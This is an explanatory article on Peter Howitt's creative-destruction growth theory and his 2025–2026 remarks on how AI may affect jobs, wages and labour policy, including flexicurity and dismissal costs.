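# Peter Howitt on AI, jobs and policy after his 2025 Nobel Prize

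## Who is Peter Howitt, and what does his theory say about new technology?

Peter Howitt is a Canadian economist and professor emeritus at Brown University. In October 2025 he won a share of the Nobel prize in economics for a theory of growth through creative destruction, in which new products and methods raise output but make older ones obsolete, along with the skills and firms tied to them. Reporters asked him that day what artificial intelligence (AI) would do to workers, and he was asked again in interviews over the following months. His answers draw on the theory and on the history of earlier technologies, and they are hard to judge without knowing what the theory covers and what it leaves out.

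Howitt was born in Guelph, Ontario, in 1946. By his account in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Peter Howitt*, he came to economics through a part-time job as a teenager with a wool broker, whose teletype machine printed prices from all over the world. The broker told him to study economics if he wanted to know why they moved. He took degrees at McGill, the University of Western Ontario and Northwestern, taught at Western Ontario for more than twenty years, and joined Brown in 2000. In 1987–88 he went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on sabbatical to work on theories of unemployment, but dropped that work after meeting Philippe Aghion, a young French economist who had just started teaching there. "Every vehicle needs an accelerator and a brake," Howitt said in The Brown Daily Herald's *Meet Peter Howitt, Brown's third Nobel laureate* (2025), describing himself as mostly the brake.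 They soon had a first version of their paper, but persuading journal editors took years, and *Econometrica* published it only in 1992.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded half of the prize to Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern, for identifying what must be in place for growth to continue, according to its announcement of 13 October 2025, *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth* (2025). Howitt and Aghion share the other half "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction". Sustained growth here means a rise in output per person that continues over generations, and it is only about two centuries old. Mokyr asked how it started. Aghion and Howitt asked how total growth in rich economies after the Second World War could be so steady despite so much upheaval among individual firms. In the United States, more than one firm in ten enters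 or leaves the market in a typical year, according to the scientific background to the prize, the Academy's *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025).

The phrase "creative destruction" goes back to Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist who set out the idea in his 1942 book *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*. Schumpeter thought that entrepreneurs with new products drove growth, but that the process would eventually bring down free-market economies. Aghion and Howitt agreed about what drives growth but rejected his prediction of collapse. In their model, the process can go on indefinitely. They also departed from Paul Romer, whose 1990 theory of growth treated new products as additions to the old ones rather than replacements. In Aghion and Howitt's model, a new product does the old one's job better, and the old one's maker loses the market.

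### The 1992 model

The model economy has one final good, which firms make using one key input, say a machine. Workers either build the machine or do research to find a better one. The amount of labour in research is n.

Each innovation is a new version of the machine, which multiplies productivity by γ (gamma), a number greater than 1. The inventor patents it and becomes the only supplier until somebody else invents the next version. Innovations arrive at random, at an average rate of λn a year, where n is the amount of research labour and λ (lambda) measures how productive researchers are. Twice as much research labour therefore brings innovations twice as often on average.

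Average growth follows directly. Each innovation raises the logarithm of output by ln γ, and λn of them arrive in an average year, so

average growth = λn · ln γ.

Why would anyone pay for the research? For the profit, which Aghion and Howitt write as π a year. But the owner earns π only until the next innovation, and that limit is the heart of the model. Suppose the patent is worth V and the interest rate is r. An investor will hold it only if it returns as much as a loan of the same size, rV. The patent brings in π each year and carries a yearly risk λn of becoming worthless, an expected loss of λnV. Setting rV equal to π − λnV gives

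V = π / (r + λn).

The risk of replacement reduces an innovation's value to its owner, as a higher interest rate would. Each innovation is therefore worth less when the economy innovates faster.

People move into research until an hour there pays, on average, as much as an hour building machines, so the wage equals λ times the value of the next innovation. This condition determines how much research takes place. If people expect a lot of research tomorrow, research today becomes less attractive, because whoever succeeds today will soon be overtaken. In an economy with a single product, growth can swing between fast and slow periods.

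As an illustration, suppose λn is 0.2 a year and γ is 1.1, so that an innovation arrives every five years on average and raises productivity by 10%. Growth is then 0.2 × ln 1.1, or about 1.9% a year, which is close to the rate rich countries have achieved. A leader lasts five years on average and has roughly a one in seven chance of lasting ten. With an interest rate of 5% and a profit of 1 a year, the innovation is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.2) = 4. If no one could ever replace it, it would be worth 1/0.05 = 20. If the rate of innovation doubles to 0.4, growth doubles to 3.8%, the average leader lasts two and a half years, and the reward for innovating falls from 4 to about 2.2.

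A real economy has many products, so the jolts to individual products average out into steady growth. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences presents a version of the model with a continuous range of products. With the numbers above, a fifth of all products improve by 10% each year and total output grows by a steady 2%, though no firm can tell whether it will lose its market that year.

In the basic model, the innovator is always an outsider. A leader who improved its own machine would raise its profit only from 1 to 1.1, and the extra 0.1 would not cover the cost of the research, whereas a newcomer would gain the whole 1.1. This oversimplifies real business. Studies that the Academy cites attribute about a quarter of average productivity growth to firms and plants entering and leaving, and the rest to those that stay open. In later versions, Aghion, Howitt and others let established firms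 innovate too, mainly to keep ahead of close rivals.

### Too little research, or too much

Aghion and Howitt (1990), in the working-paper version of *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, pointed out that an unregulated market could produce too much growth, because innovators ignore the loss they inflict on the firm they replace. The model therefore doesn't straightforwardly support a call for more innovation.

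Profit in the model rises in proportion to productivity. With the illustrative numbers, a newcomer who earns 1 has displaced a leader who earned 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Only 0.09 of the newcomer's profit is new to the economy. The rest is taken from the old leader, which economists call business stealing. The newcomer has no reason to subtract the old leader's loss when deciding how much to spend on research.

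An opposing effect is that later innovators build on the idea without paying for it. The 0.09 gain in profit continues after the next machine arrives, and every later improvement multiplies it, so on average it grows by 2% a year forever. At 5% interest, that stream is worth 0.09/(0.05 − 0.02), or about 3. The innovator collects 4, so if only profit counted, the market would be paying too much for research. But customers and workers usually gain from a better machine too. If their gain is as large as the gain in profit, the total is 6 and the market is paying too little. Monopoly prices push in the same direction, because they discourage firms from using the new machine as widely as they should.

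The theory alone cannot settle whether a market innovates too fast or too slowly; that takes measurement. The Academy reads the evidence as pointing clearly to too little growth in whole economies, citing work by Jones and Williams and by Atkeson and Burstein. Particular industries may still spend too much on research aimed mainly at taking customers from a rival, which makes a uniform subsidy for all research poorly targeted. A race between firms to build the next AI system therefore does not by itself show whether society gains from building it at that speed.

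### The conflict at the centre of growth

When Howitt explains the theory to a general audience, he talks mostly about a conflict between old and new, and little about γ and λ. He said at his news conference that technological progress benefits most of society, but "it also generates a lot of harm for certain people", those whose skills or equipment lose their value (Brown University, 2025). In an interview with the University of Western Ontario's alumni magazine, he placed this conflict "at the heart of economic growth" and said that how a country resolves it decides whether the country succeeds or stagnates (Stacey, *The interview*).

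The example shows why the losers fight. A leading firm that faces replacement is worth 4. If it could persuade a government to shut out every newcomer, it would be worth 20. It would therefore pay up to 16, four times its present value, for a law that stopped growth. A patent doesn't give the firm this protection, because it covers the old machine and customers want the new one. Howitt's point about politics therefore follows from the formula for V, and it doesn't depend on business leaders being unusually wicked or short-sighted.

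When Howitt speaks of livelihoods destroyed, he is relying more on history and on a 1994 paper he wrote with Aghion than on the equations of their 1992 model. In the 1992 model, the people who lose are the owners of overtaken firms, and even they lose only on paper, because a single representative consumer owns every firm and cares only about total consumption. The Academy calls this a drastic simplification. The 1994 paper takes up unemployment. In it, faster innovation ends jobs more often, and workers need time to find new ones.

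In the basic model, each innovation improves an existing product and is much like the one before. Howitt classes AI differently, as a general-purpose technology, which is one that is used across most of the economy and prompts many further inventions, such as steam power, electricity or computing. In Brown University's *Q&A with Peter Howitt* (2025), he described AI as a continuation of the computer revolution, greatly accelerated. Economists, including Aghion and Howitt, have extended the model to cover general-purpose technologies, and in the extended versions a new one can slow productivity at first and widen the gap between wages. The original model and its extensions give reasons to expect disruption and eventual gain from AI, but they don't include estimates of the size or timing of either.

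### Where he spoke, and how well his words survive

Howitt's remarks of October 2025 that drew the most attention appear in print mainly as excerpts that reporters chose. The longest set on AI is in an Agence France-Presse story, Khaleej Times' *Job-destroying potential* (2025). Brown's student newspaper covered the same event in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown professor wins Nobel Prize in economics*. Both quote Howitt calling AI a conflict that is "going to have to be regulated", though the wording of the sentence differs slightly. Both also print his next remark, that private incentives in an unregulated market will not resolve the conflict in the way that is best for society. Only the agency's version continues the sentence, adding that we don't know what will come of it. The substance of his remarks is therefore reliable, but the exact wording and full length of each sentence are uncertain.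 The excerpts leave out the questions and any qualifications he made between the quoted lines. The question-and-answer interviews, which begin late in 2025, fill much of that gap, though editors trimmed several of them.

- 13 October 2025: the virtual news conference at Brown. The university posted a video; the printed quotations are press excerpts.
- 13 October 2025: calls with the press. The Canadian Press' *Dream of a lifetime* (2025) has short excerpts from one early that morning. A three-minute telephone interview survives as a recording, Nobel Prize Outreach's *First reactions* (2025).
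- The following week: an interview with The Brown Daily Herald, in excerpts.
- November 2025: interviews with The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet (4 November), and McGill News, the alumni magazine of his first university.
- Late 2025: the Brown Political Review interview, Segarra, in *The Creatively-Destructive Path to the Nobel*, in question-and-answer form, edited for length and clarity. It has his fullest answer on labour policy.
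- 4 December 2025: Brown's own Q&A, with full questions and answers. Pelletier (2026) printed a shortened interview with some of the same answers in Brown Alumni Magazine the following June.
- 6 December 2025: a filmed interview in Stockholm, Nobel Prize Outreach's *Peter Howitt, prize in economic sciences 2025*, with nearly five minutes on the possibilities and risks of AI.
- 8 December 2025: the prize lecture at Stockholm University, "Creative Destruction and Economic Growth", which Brown University (2025) covered.
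- 9 December 2025: a radio interview, Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Peter Howitt on the transformative power of AI* (2025), as an edited transcript.
- 2026: a podcast conversation with a transcript, Nobel Prize Outreach's *They showed how new technology can drive sustained growth*. In it Howitt mentions that his talks now deal less with the technical side of his work and more with its social impact.
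- Undated, after the prize: Stacey's interview for the Western Ontario magazine, in question-and-answer form.

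## What did Howitt expect AI to do to jobs?

Two news agencies gave different impressions of Howitt's news conference on 13 October 2025. Agence France-Presse led with the danger in a story that ran in the Philippines as Inquirer's *Nobel economist warns of artificial intelligence's dangers* (2025), and quoted him on AI's "amazing potential for destroying other jobs or replacing highly skilled labor". The Canadian Press, in a report that CTV News carried, quoted him saying that mass unemployment "is always predicted from new technologies, and typically it doesn't happen".

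Howitt held both views, and they are compatible because AI can eliminate many jobs without raising unemployment, provided that other jobs appear and people can move into them. Each agency's story also included some of the other view. In the French story, Howitt points to steam, electricity and the telecoms boom of the 1990s as technologies that enhanced labour as well as replacing it. The Canadian story notes that some people lose out along the way. He gave neither agency a forecast. On how AI would come to enhance people's work, he said, "I wish I had specific answers, but I don't."

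Joel Mokyr, who shared the prize, sounded more certain than Howitt when he spoke to reporters the same day. "Machines don't replace us. They move us to more interesting, more challenging work," he said, according to Inquirer. He worried less about technological unemployment, meaning lasting joblessness caused by machines, than about a shortage of workers as populations age. Ageing would make it easier for an economy to absorb displaced workers, but it would help a displaced copywriter less if the vacancies are in nursing. Howitt's claim is easier to defend than Mokyr's because it describes a pattern rather than a rule.

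### The argument from history

In most of his later interviews, Howitt argued that when a general-purpose technology arrives, people can see which jobs it threatens but not which jobs it will create, because the new jobs depend on further inventions that nobody has made yet. So people predict mass unemployment, as they did with steam, electricity and computers. He told Cassoff (2025), in *Head over heels in love with economics*, that none of the three really drove up unemployment. His example was Henry Ford, whose assembly-line workers had no special skills but earned unprecedented wages.

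Howitt's favourite example is farming. About 150 years ago, half of all North Americans had to work on farms, he said in the 2026 Nobel Prize Outreach podcast, and today a little over 1% can feed everybody. If someone had told those farmers what was coming, they would have asked what the other 49% were going to do, and the true answer (fly jets, repair cars, write blogs) would have made no sense to them.

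Howitt also argued that technology changes which skills are valuable within existing occupations. In an interview with Carmichael (2025), *What's worrying Canada's Nobel Prize-winning economist*, he gave the example of radiologists. Computers can already do much of their work on images, but radiologists still have to explain diagnoses to frightened patients and talk through treatment. AI could make doctors who are good at that much more productive. He added that these are not necessarily the skills radiologists trained in, so an individual radiologist could lose a good deal even if the profession thrives.

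Steam, electricity and computers are only three cases, and all of them left people a wide range of mental work to move into. AI may not, because it competes for that work, as Howitt acknowledged when he spoke of highly skilled labour. He answers that nobody in 1875 could have named the new jobs either. That is a fair reply to anyone who is certain no new jobs will appear, but it isn't evidence that there will be enough of them.

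### Why he thinks the gains will take decades

If AI follows the earlier pattern, it will be slow to make economies richer. Howitt likes to quote a remark by Robert Solow, an earlier Nobel laureate in growth economics, that one could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. He explained this to Carmichael with examples from the 1980s. People spent hours learning to use their word processors while their employers kept hiring secretaries, and everyone kept making photocopies even though digital files should have saved paper. An office that runs the old and new methods together has to pay for both, and its output rises only a little.

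Offices eventually drop the old method, but that takes further inventions and a lot of reorganisation. Language models need an extra step because they are intermediate products, which other firms use to make something else, and gross domestic product counts only final goods and services. The benefit to society has to come from hospitals, factories and law firms that produce more with the same resources. Howitt thinks it may be decades before anyone knows where the real gains are.

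US productivity figures so far are consistent with Howitt's account of the delay, but they can't confirm it because they are also consistent with AI having no great effect on productivity. Output per hour in American business rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which is close to the average since the Second World War.

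The delay should protect jobs for a while, since a firm running two methods needs people for both. Yet Howitt told Brown University that most people may see "nothing but negative effects" from such a technology, and that this can last a long time. Both can be true if firms cut back on hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, or if they replace people with software that is only slightly cheaper. In either case, workers are hurt early, when there is little new wealth to compensate them.

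### What the theory adds

Howitt concedes that a good outcome isn't guaranteed. He said in the Nobel Prize Outreach podcast that no theorem in economics makes it inevitable, though he sees every reason to expect it. He also told Cassoff that some people who lose their jobs never recover. In one interview he sounded more certain, telling Stacey that a new technology "always" turns out to do more to make jobs productive than to destroy them, though that "always" describes three or four past cases.

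His own research supports a more cautious view. In *Growth and Unemployment*, Aghion and Howitt (1994) found that growth affects unemployment in two opposite ways when workers need time to find new jobs. A firm pays to create a job now and earns the returns over several years, so if growth raises those returns, firms create more jobs. This capitalisation effect lowers unemployment. But faster innovation also makes jobs obsolete sooner, so more people are out of work at any time and firms have less reason to open vacancies. Aghion and Howitt call this the creative destruction effect.

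A standard formula shows how the two effects can cancel out. If a fraction s of workers lose their jobs each month and a fraction f of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at s/(s + f). Suppose s is 1.5% and f is 30%. Unemployment is then about 4.8%. If faster innovation doubles job losses to 3% a month, unemployment rises to 9.1%, and if firms also become reluctant to hire, so that f drops to 25%, it reaches 10.7%. To bring it back to 4.8%, the unemployed would have to find work twice as fast as before. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

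Which effect is larger depends on whether growth comes from larger or more frequent innovations, and on how far different products complement each other, as Aghion and Howitt showed in an earlier version of the paper, *Growth and Unemployment* (1991). Economists later found a weak link between growth and unemployment in data from rich countries, with faster growth accompanying slightly lower unemployment, if anything. This mildly supports Howitt's view, but no innovation in those data spread as quickly as AI has.

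### Have workers kept their share?

Howitt told Segarra that the share of wages in national income has remained constant, and that labour has gained as much as capital from technology in the long run. This was roughly true in the United States for half a century, but stopped being true long before he said it. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in a speech that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

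The share has continued to fall, from 63.9% at the start of 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, according to the newsletter Popular Information. Fortune (2026) reported that it was already at a record low in the third quarter of 2025, shortly before the interview with Segarra appeared. A different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of national income, was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

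AI can't have caused most of this decline. By Fortune's figures, workers' average share for the 2020s was already down to 55.6%, and most of the fall to that level came before ChatGPT was released. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) put the recent part of the decline in the context of bargaining power, which workers gained briefly in the pandemic and have been losing since.

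Pay can also rise while labour's share falls. Hourly pay, measured in terms of what businesses produce, equals output per hour multiplied by labour's share of it. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.1% and the share fell 1.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Pay on this measure therefore rose about 0.5%, roughly a quarter of what it would have if the share had stayed constant. American workers gained from that year's productivity growth, but much less than the owners of capital did.

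### A faster technology

In the farm example, the move off the land took 150 years, a point Howitt came to stress only later. Farming's share of the population fell from 50% to 1%, or by about 2.6% a year. If a working life lasts forty years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, so an occupation can shrink almost as fast as farming did without anyone losing a job, as long as young people go into other work. If the same change took fifteen years, the occupation would have to shrink by about 23% a year, and most of the people in it would have to leave in mid-career.

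When the interviewer for the Nobel Prize Outreach podcast raised the pace of change, Howitt agreed that AI is happening "a lot faster" and said "we don't have 150 years to find these new occupations". He had called AI a great acceleration the previous December, but here he accepted that its speed weakens his comparison with earlier technologies. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia warned more starkly in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt and AI may give them only a few years. Korinek helped organise a statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers.

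Speed is also hard to reconcile with Howitt's point about productivity. If AI is quicker than electricity in every respect, the gains should also arrive sooner, and the transition may be short. In the bad case, which the history of steam and electricity doesn't rule out, firms stop hiring for old jobs within a few years but take decades to invent new ones.

### The evidence of 2026

The most detailed evidence on which jobs AI is affecting comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do, then compared employment across the groups and by age.

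Overall they found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline result is that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

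The details partly support Howitt's view of how technology works. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them. Where they mainly use it to help them do the task, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may substitute for the kind of knowledge people get from formal education and complement the kind they get from practice. Howitt's example of the radiologist fits this rather well. But a radiologist who is good with patients once needed a first job, and first jobs seem to be disappearing. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and much less from firms dismissing them. Nearly all of Howitt's examples concern workers displaced by a machine rather than young people who were never hired.

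It is still unclear how much of this AI has caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap narrows when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes high borrowing costs a less likely explanation.

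Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, according to a brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. A generally weak market for young workers would not by itself explain the pattern in the ADP data, because young people's employment in that data grew in the less exposed jobs.

So far, Howitt has been right about mass unemployment. But four years is a short time by the standards of his argument, and the systems firms are adopting today are far more capable than those of 2022.

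### Creativity, inequality and "don't panic"

In late 2025 Howitt thought that human creativity was still safe from AI. He told Segarra that he knew of no AI model that had it, and that language models imitate patterns in their data and don't really generate ideas spontaneously. But he immediately added that people may do something similar and that "we just don't know yet".

Creativity could protect few jobs even if people keep some edge in it. A model might be able to work out a new result once a person has chosen the problem and guided the approach. Choosing and guiding is a different job from the one most researchers trained for, and there may be fewer such jobs. The other strengths Howitt thought people might keep, empathy and communication, don't depend on who has the ideas.

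By December 2025 Howitt was also talking about inequality. While preparing his Nobel lecture, he had asked ChatGPT for a paragraph on AI's potential to destroy jobs, and within five seconds he had one that he thought was accurate and even subtle. He told Marketplace that a really good speechwriter could use such drafts to work ten times as fast, and "that's a recipe for growing inequality". Unless clients want ten times as many speeches, the best writers will take work from the rest. Howitt said new services might prevent this by making other people just as productive.

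In April 2026, Howitt gave a lecture on AI and the labour market at Emory University in Atlanta, where he advised students not to panic. According to Emory University's *Nobel laureate economist's talk focuses on 'creative destruction'*, he said he couldn't tell them exactly what to expect. Still, he was more specific than he had been in October. He saw growing risk in customer service, coding and business software, and less in health care, education, government and human resources, where empathy matters most. Software development and customer service are also among Brynjolfsson and colleagues' case studies.

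Howitt's forecast had hardly changed by the time of the Nobel Prize Outreach podcast, recorded about six months after the prize. He still expected painful losses first, then new and mostly better jobs. In October he had been answering people who feared that there would be no work, but now he was more concerned with who would benefit. Asked whether innovation would bring all of humanity along, he said he was "not entirely confident". He thought the world would soon be rich enough to take care of everybody, "whether they can find a job or not", but doubted that it would organise itself to do so, and he pointed to the influence of billionaires in American politics.

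## What did he want governments to do for workers and about AI?

In October 2025, Howitt said the conflict over AI and jobs was "going to have to be regulated" because private incentives would not settle it well. He named no rule, agency or law, so the remark alone could support policies as different as licences for AI developers and a larger unemployment benefit. He also said that "we don't know what the creative destruction effects are going to be", according to Inquirer.

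Howitt was clearer on 9 December, when Marketplace asked whether he would let AI develop without regulation. He said no, because people can choose how to develop a technology, and some choices destroy more jobs while others make more jobs productive. He seems to have meant mainly that governments should steer AI towards uses that help workers. He didn't mention safety tests or limits on what AI systems may do.

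### Why firms may automate too much

A firm that replaces a worker counts the wage as a saving, but whether society saves anything depends on what the worker does next. Suppose software that costs $45,000 a year to run can do the job of someone paid $50,000. The firm gains $5,000 a year by switching. If the worker finds another job worth $50,000, society gains the same $5,000. If the best job she can find is worth $30,000, she loses $20,000 and society as a whole is $15,000 worse off. The firm switches in both cases. (The example is not Howitt's, but it is a simple case in which his claim about private incentives holds.)

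The employer ignores the loss to the worker, much as an innovator in the 1992 model ignores the loss to the firm it replaces, an effect known as business stealing. The problem disappears if displaced workers quickly find jobs as good as their old ones. The case for steering is therefore strongest if Howitt's optimism about new jobs proves wrong or premature.

Language models are hard to steer toward helping workers rather than replacing them, because the same model can help a lawyer draft contracts faster or do the work of a junior lawyer the firm would otherwise have hired. The developer may not know which it will do. A tax on software that replaces people would require officials to classify every use.

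### Why the losers matter politically

Howitt also argued to Marketplace that if most people in a democracy do not support the technology, the country will have trouble using it to its full advantage, because "people are going to find ways to block it" through politics.

If a new technology gives $1,000 to each of 40 voters and takes $500 from each of the other 60, total income rises by $10,000, but a majority would vote against it. If the winners paid each loser $550, every loser would come out $50 ahead and every winner would still keep $175. The winners should be willing to pay this compensation because the technology would not be adopted without it.

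But once the technology is in place, the winners have less reason to keep paying the losers. Losers who expect this will oppose the technology from the start, so there is good reason to set up a safety net before the losses occur. The argument is also weaker when the losers are few. If AI mainly hurts young programmers and customer-service staff, they can't outvote everyone else. The case for helping them is then a moral one, which Howitt also made when he told Stacey that society has "an obligation to try to help people with this transition".

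### His proposals

Howitt gave most of his detail on policy after October, beginning with schools. On 4 November he told Carmichael that education should put more weight on teamwork, leadership, empathy and co-operation. He thought this was "mostly a matter of emphasis", and that research on what people gain from schooling had supported it even before AI. In the interview with Segarra late in 2025 he added creativity, which he thought American students had more of than their test scores suggest. These skills may not keep their value throughout a pupil's forty-year career, and better schools do little for workers who are displaced at fifty.

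He told Segarra that flexicurity was a good model for people already at work. This system, associated with Denmark, combines easy dismissal with generous unemployment benefits and retraining. He emphasised the benefits and the retraining, which should help people move into growing industries. In the same answer, he praised European countries that make it difficult to dismiss long-serving workers. He argued that if a firm can't easily dismiss its staff, it will look for innovations that make them more productive, and inventors will have more reason to supply such innovations.

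He also wanted governments, businesses and universities to work together. He gave Segarra two American examples: the Department of Agriculture encouraged the land-grant universities to spread new farming methods, and the Department of Defense set protocols for the internet and subsidised early computing. Those programmes produced and spread technology, but in the interview with Stacey, published after the prize, he applied the same idea to helping displaced workers. In the 2026 podcast from Nobel Prize Outreach, he was more specific. Businesses know which technologies they are about to introduce, so he wanted governments to help colleges find out what those are and train people for the jobs that will follow. This could help with jobs a year or two away, but it can't do much about the jobs his optimism rests on, which depend on inventions nobody has made.

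He did not specify a budget for any of this, the level of benefits or the cost of a dismissal. In *AI*, an undated World Economic Forum video, he explains why he believes "we'll all be winners" from AI and why governments still have a duty to people whose jobs it affects. His remarks to Segarra suggest how both can be true. He said that everyone alive today has gained from the first Industrial Revolution, but that the hand workers whose skills it devalued were "long gone".

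### Should dismissal be easy or hard?

Howitt's two pieces of advice on dismissal conflict with each other. Flexicurity lets firms dismiss people cheaply and relies on the state to look after them, while dismissal costs are meant to make firms keep people. He recognized the problem and told Segarra that firing should be difficult but possible, because if it is impossible, the changes an economy needs may be impossible too.

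Suppose a firm can buy either software that replaces 20 long-serving workers and saves $1 million a year, or a tool that helps its whole staff and brings in $900,000 a year. It will choose the software. If each dismissal costs the firm $30,000, the total is $600,000, or $120,000 a year over five years. The software is then worth $880,000 a year, so the firm buys the tool. At $250,000 per dismissal, the software is worth nothing to the firm, and a firm with no helpful tool to buy would keep its old methods. A moderate dismissal cost can therefore change the kind of technology a firm chooses, but a very high one can stop it from changing its methods at all. The policy also spares officials from classifying software, since the employer knows how it will use the software and bears the cost.

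It has two weaknesses. A new firm has no long-serving staff, so it can automate from the start without paying anything. And a firm that expects to pay for dismissals will be more careful about hiring. In the earlier illustration of job flows, if dismissal costs reduce both job losses and the rate at which unemployed people find work by a fifth, unemployment stays at 4.8%, but the average spell without work rises from 3.3 months to 4.2. That matters for AI in particular, because the losses that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers come mainly from reduced hiring. Protection for long-serving staff wouldn't help them and could make their position worse.

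Research on dismissal rules gives Howitt's idea only partial support. In *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2014) compared American states, which adopted laws against unfair dismissal at different times. Innovation increased after states adopted them, especially where the law stopped employers from dismissing people in bad faith. They argue that employees take more risks with new ideas when an employer can't dismiss them once an idea succeeds. This supports some protection, but it doesn't show that the innovations were the kind that helps workers.

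Howitt's co-author Philippe Aghion has less encouraging results from France, where many labour rules, including extra duties when making people redundant, apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that firms just below the threshold were less likely to innovate, and estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by more than 5%. The loss was in small improvements, while firms that still innovated tended to aim for bigger breakthroughs, which the working-paper version described as labour-saving. A firm that wants to stay below 50 employees has a reason to prefer labour-saving technology, the opposite of what Howitt hoped for. This isn't a direct test of his proposal, because the French rules depend on a firm's size and cover much more than dismissal.

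Most American employers can already dismiss people easily, so in the United States flexicurity would mainly mean better benefits and training, and a modest dismissal cost could be added without making the labour market rigid. In France, it would mean loosening the country's rules on dismissal. The economists Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole have proposed one way to combine Howitt's two aims, a tax on each layoff that helps pay for unemployment benefits. Firms could still dismiss anyone they liked, but they would pay for part of the loss they caused.

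### Do benefits and retraining work?

In *Danish Flexicurity* (2022), the Danish economists Kreiner and Svarer reviewed the Danish system's record, including evidence from randomised experiments. They concluded that easy dismissal and generous benefits are not enough by themselves. Denmark also requires people on benefits to take part in job-search and training programmes, and it spends more on such programmes than any other country in the OECD, the group of mostly rich economies. A government that copied only easy dismissal, the cheap part, would leave out the programmes the system depends on.

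Danish unemployment insurance replaces up to 90% of previous pay, but payments are capped, so a well-paid professional gets a much smaller share. The cap matters if AI replaces highly skilled labour, as Howitt said it might. A programmer with a large mortgage would be less secure than a shop worker with the same insurance.

The evidence on retraining is modestly favourable. Card, Kluve and Weber (2018), in *What Works?*, combined estimates from more than 200 studies of programmes for the unemployed, including training, job-search help and subsidised jobs. The average effect was close to zero in the short run and became more positive two to three years after the programme ended. Programmes that built skills had larger long-run gains than most others. So retraining can help, but participants need an income in the meantime. Most of the programmes prepared people for occupations that already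 existed and were hiring. If AI changes those occupations within the same two or three years, retraining may work less well than it did in these studies.

In *Creative Destruction and Subjective Well-Being* (2016), Aghion, Akcigit, Deaton and Roulet tested more directly whether a safety net makes creative destruction easier to live with. They matched job creation and job destruction in American metropolitan areas with survey answers about life satisfaction. Job creation was associated with higher well-being and job destruction with lower. Total turnover was associated with higher well-being, more clearly when they accounted for unemployment. The link between job destruction and lower well-being was weaker in states with more generous unemployment insurance, though these states differ from others in many ways, so the insurance may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the results fit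 what Howitt would expect, which is that people can tolerate a lot of upheaval if losing a job doesn't ruin them.

### Aghion's version

Aghion supports flexicurity more firmly than Howitt does. In the Nobel Prize Outreach podcast, he said the state should retrain people who lose their jobs and help them find new ones, and anyone working or training should have a decent income. In *Only creative destruction will boost European competitiveness*, an opinion article in Ara, he proposed that the state cover displaced workers' wages while they retrain.

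He accepts that firms must be able to lay people off, but he wants governments to discourage them from using employees "as toilet paper", as he said in the podcast. He would reward employers who teach their staff initiative, teamwork and leadership, so that they leave better prepared for their next job. This is gentler than a dismissal cost, and it may be a better response to AI because it helps workers get hired elsewhere and doesn't tie them to one firm.

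In Brussels on 16 November 2026, Aghion urged the European Union to strengthen protection for workers facing disruption, encourage new companies in the AI market and loosen its limits on state aid to industry, according to Euronews' *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (2026). He also praised Denmark's combination of flexible employment and strong support for the unemployed, according to BriefTea's short summary of the report, *Nobel economist Aghion says AI can grow Europe's economy*. Howitt has talked about protecting workers mainly as a way to prevent people harmed by AI from blocking it. Aghion, speaking to governments worried that their AI industries are too small, presented protection and faster innovation as one package.

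### The statement of July 2026

By mid-2026 many other economists were also calling for AI that helps workers. *We Must Act Now*, the statement that Korinek helped organise, came out on 13 July with 16 Nobel laureates among its signatories. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, printed its three points. The first is that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. The second is that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with large-scale job losses among the risks and big gains in living standards among the opportunities. The third is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people. Daron Acemoglu, a laureate long sceptical of large claims about AI and productivity, signed the statement and said that recent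 advances had made him more worried about near-term disruption.

The third point is close to what Howitt had said in December. It is unclear whether he signed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement as organiser doesn't mention him, and he isn't among the six laureates whom Silicon Canals named from the public list. But another ten laureates signed on the first day, and the number of signatories was approaching 2,000 two days later, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

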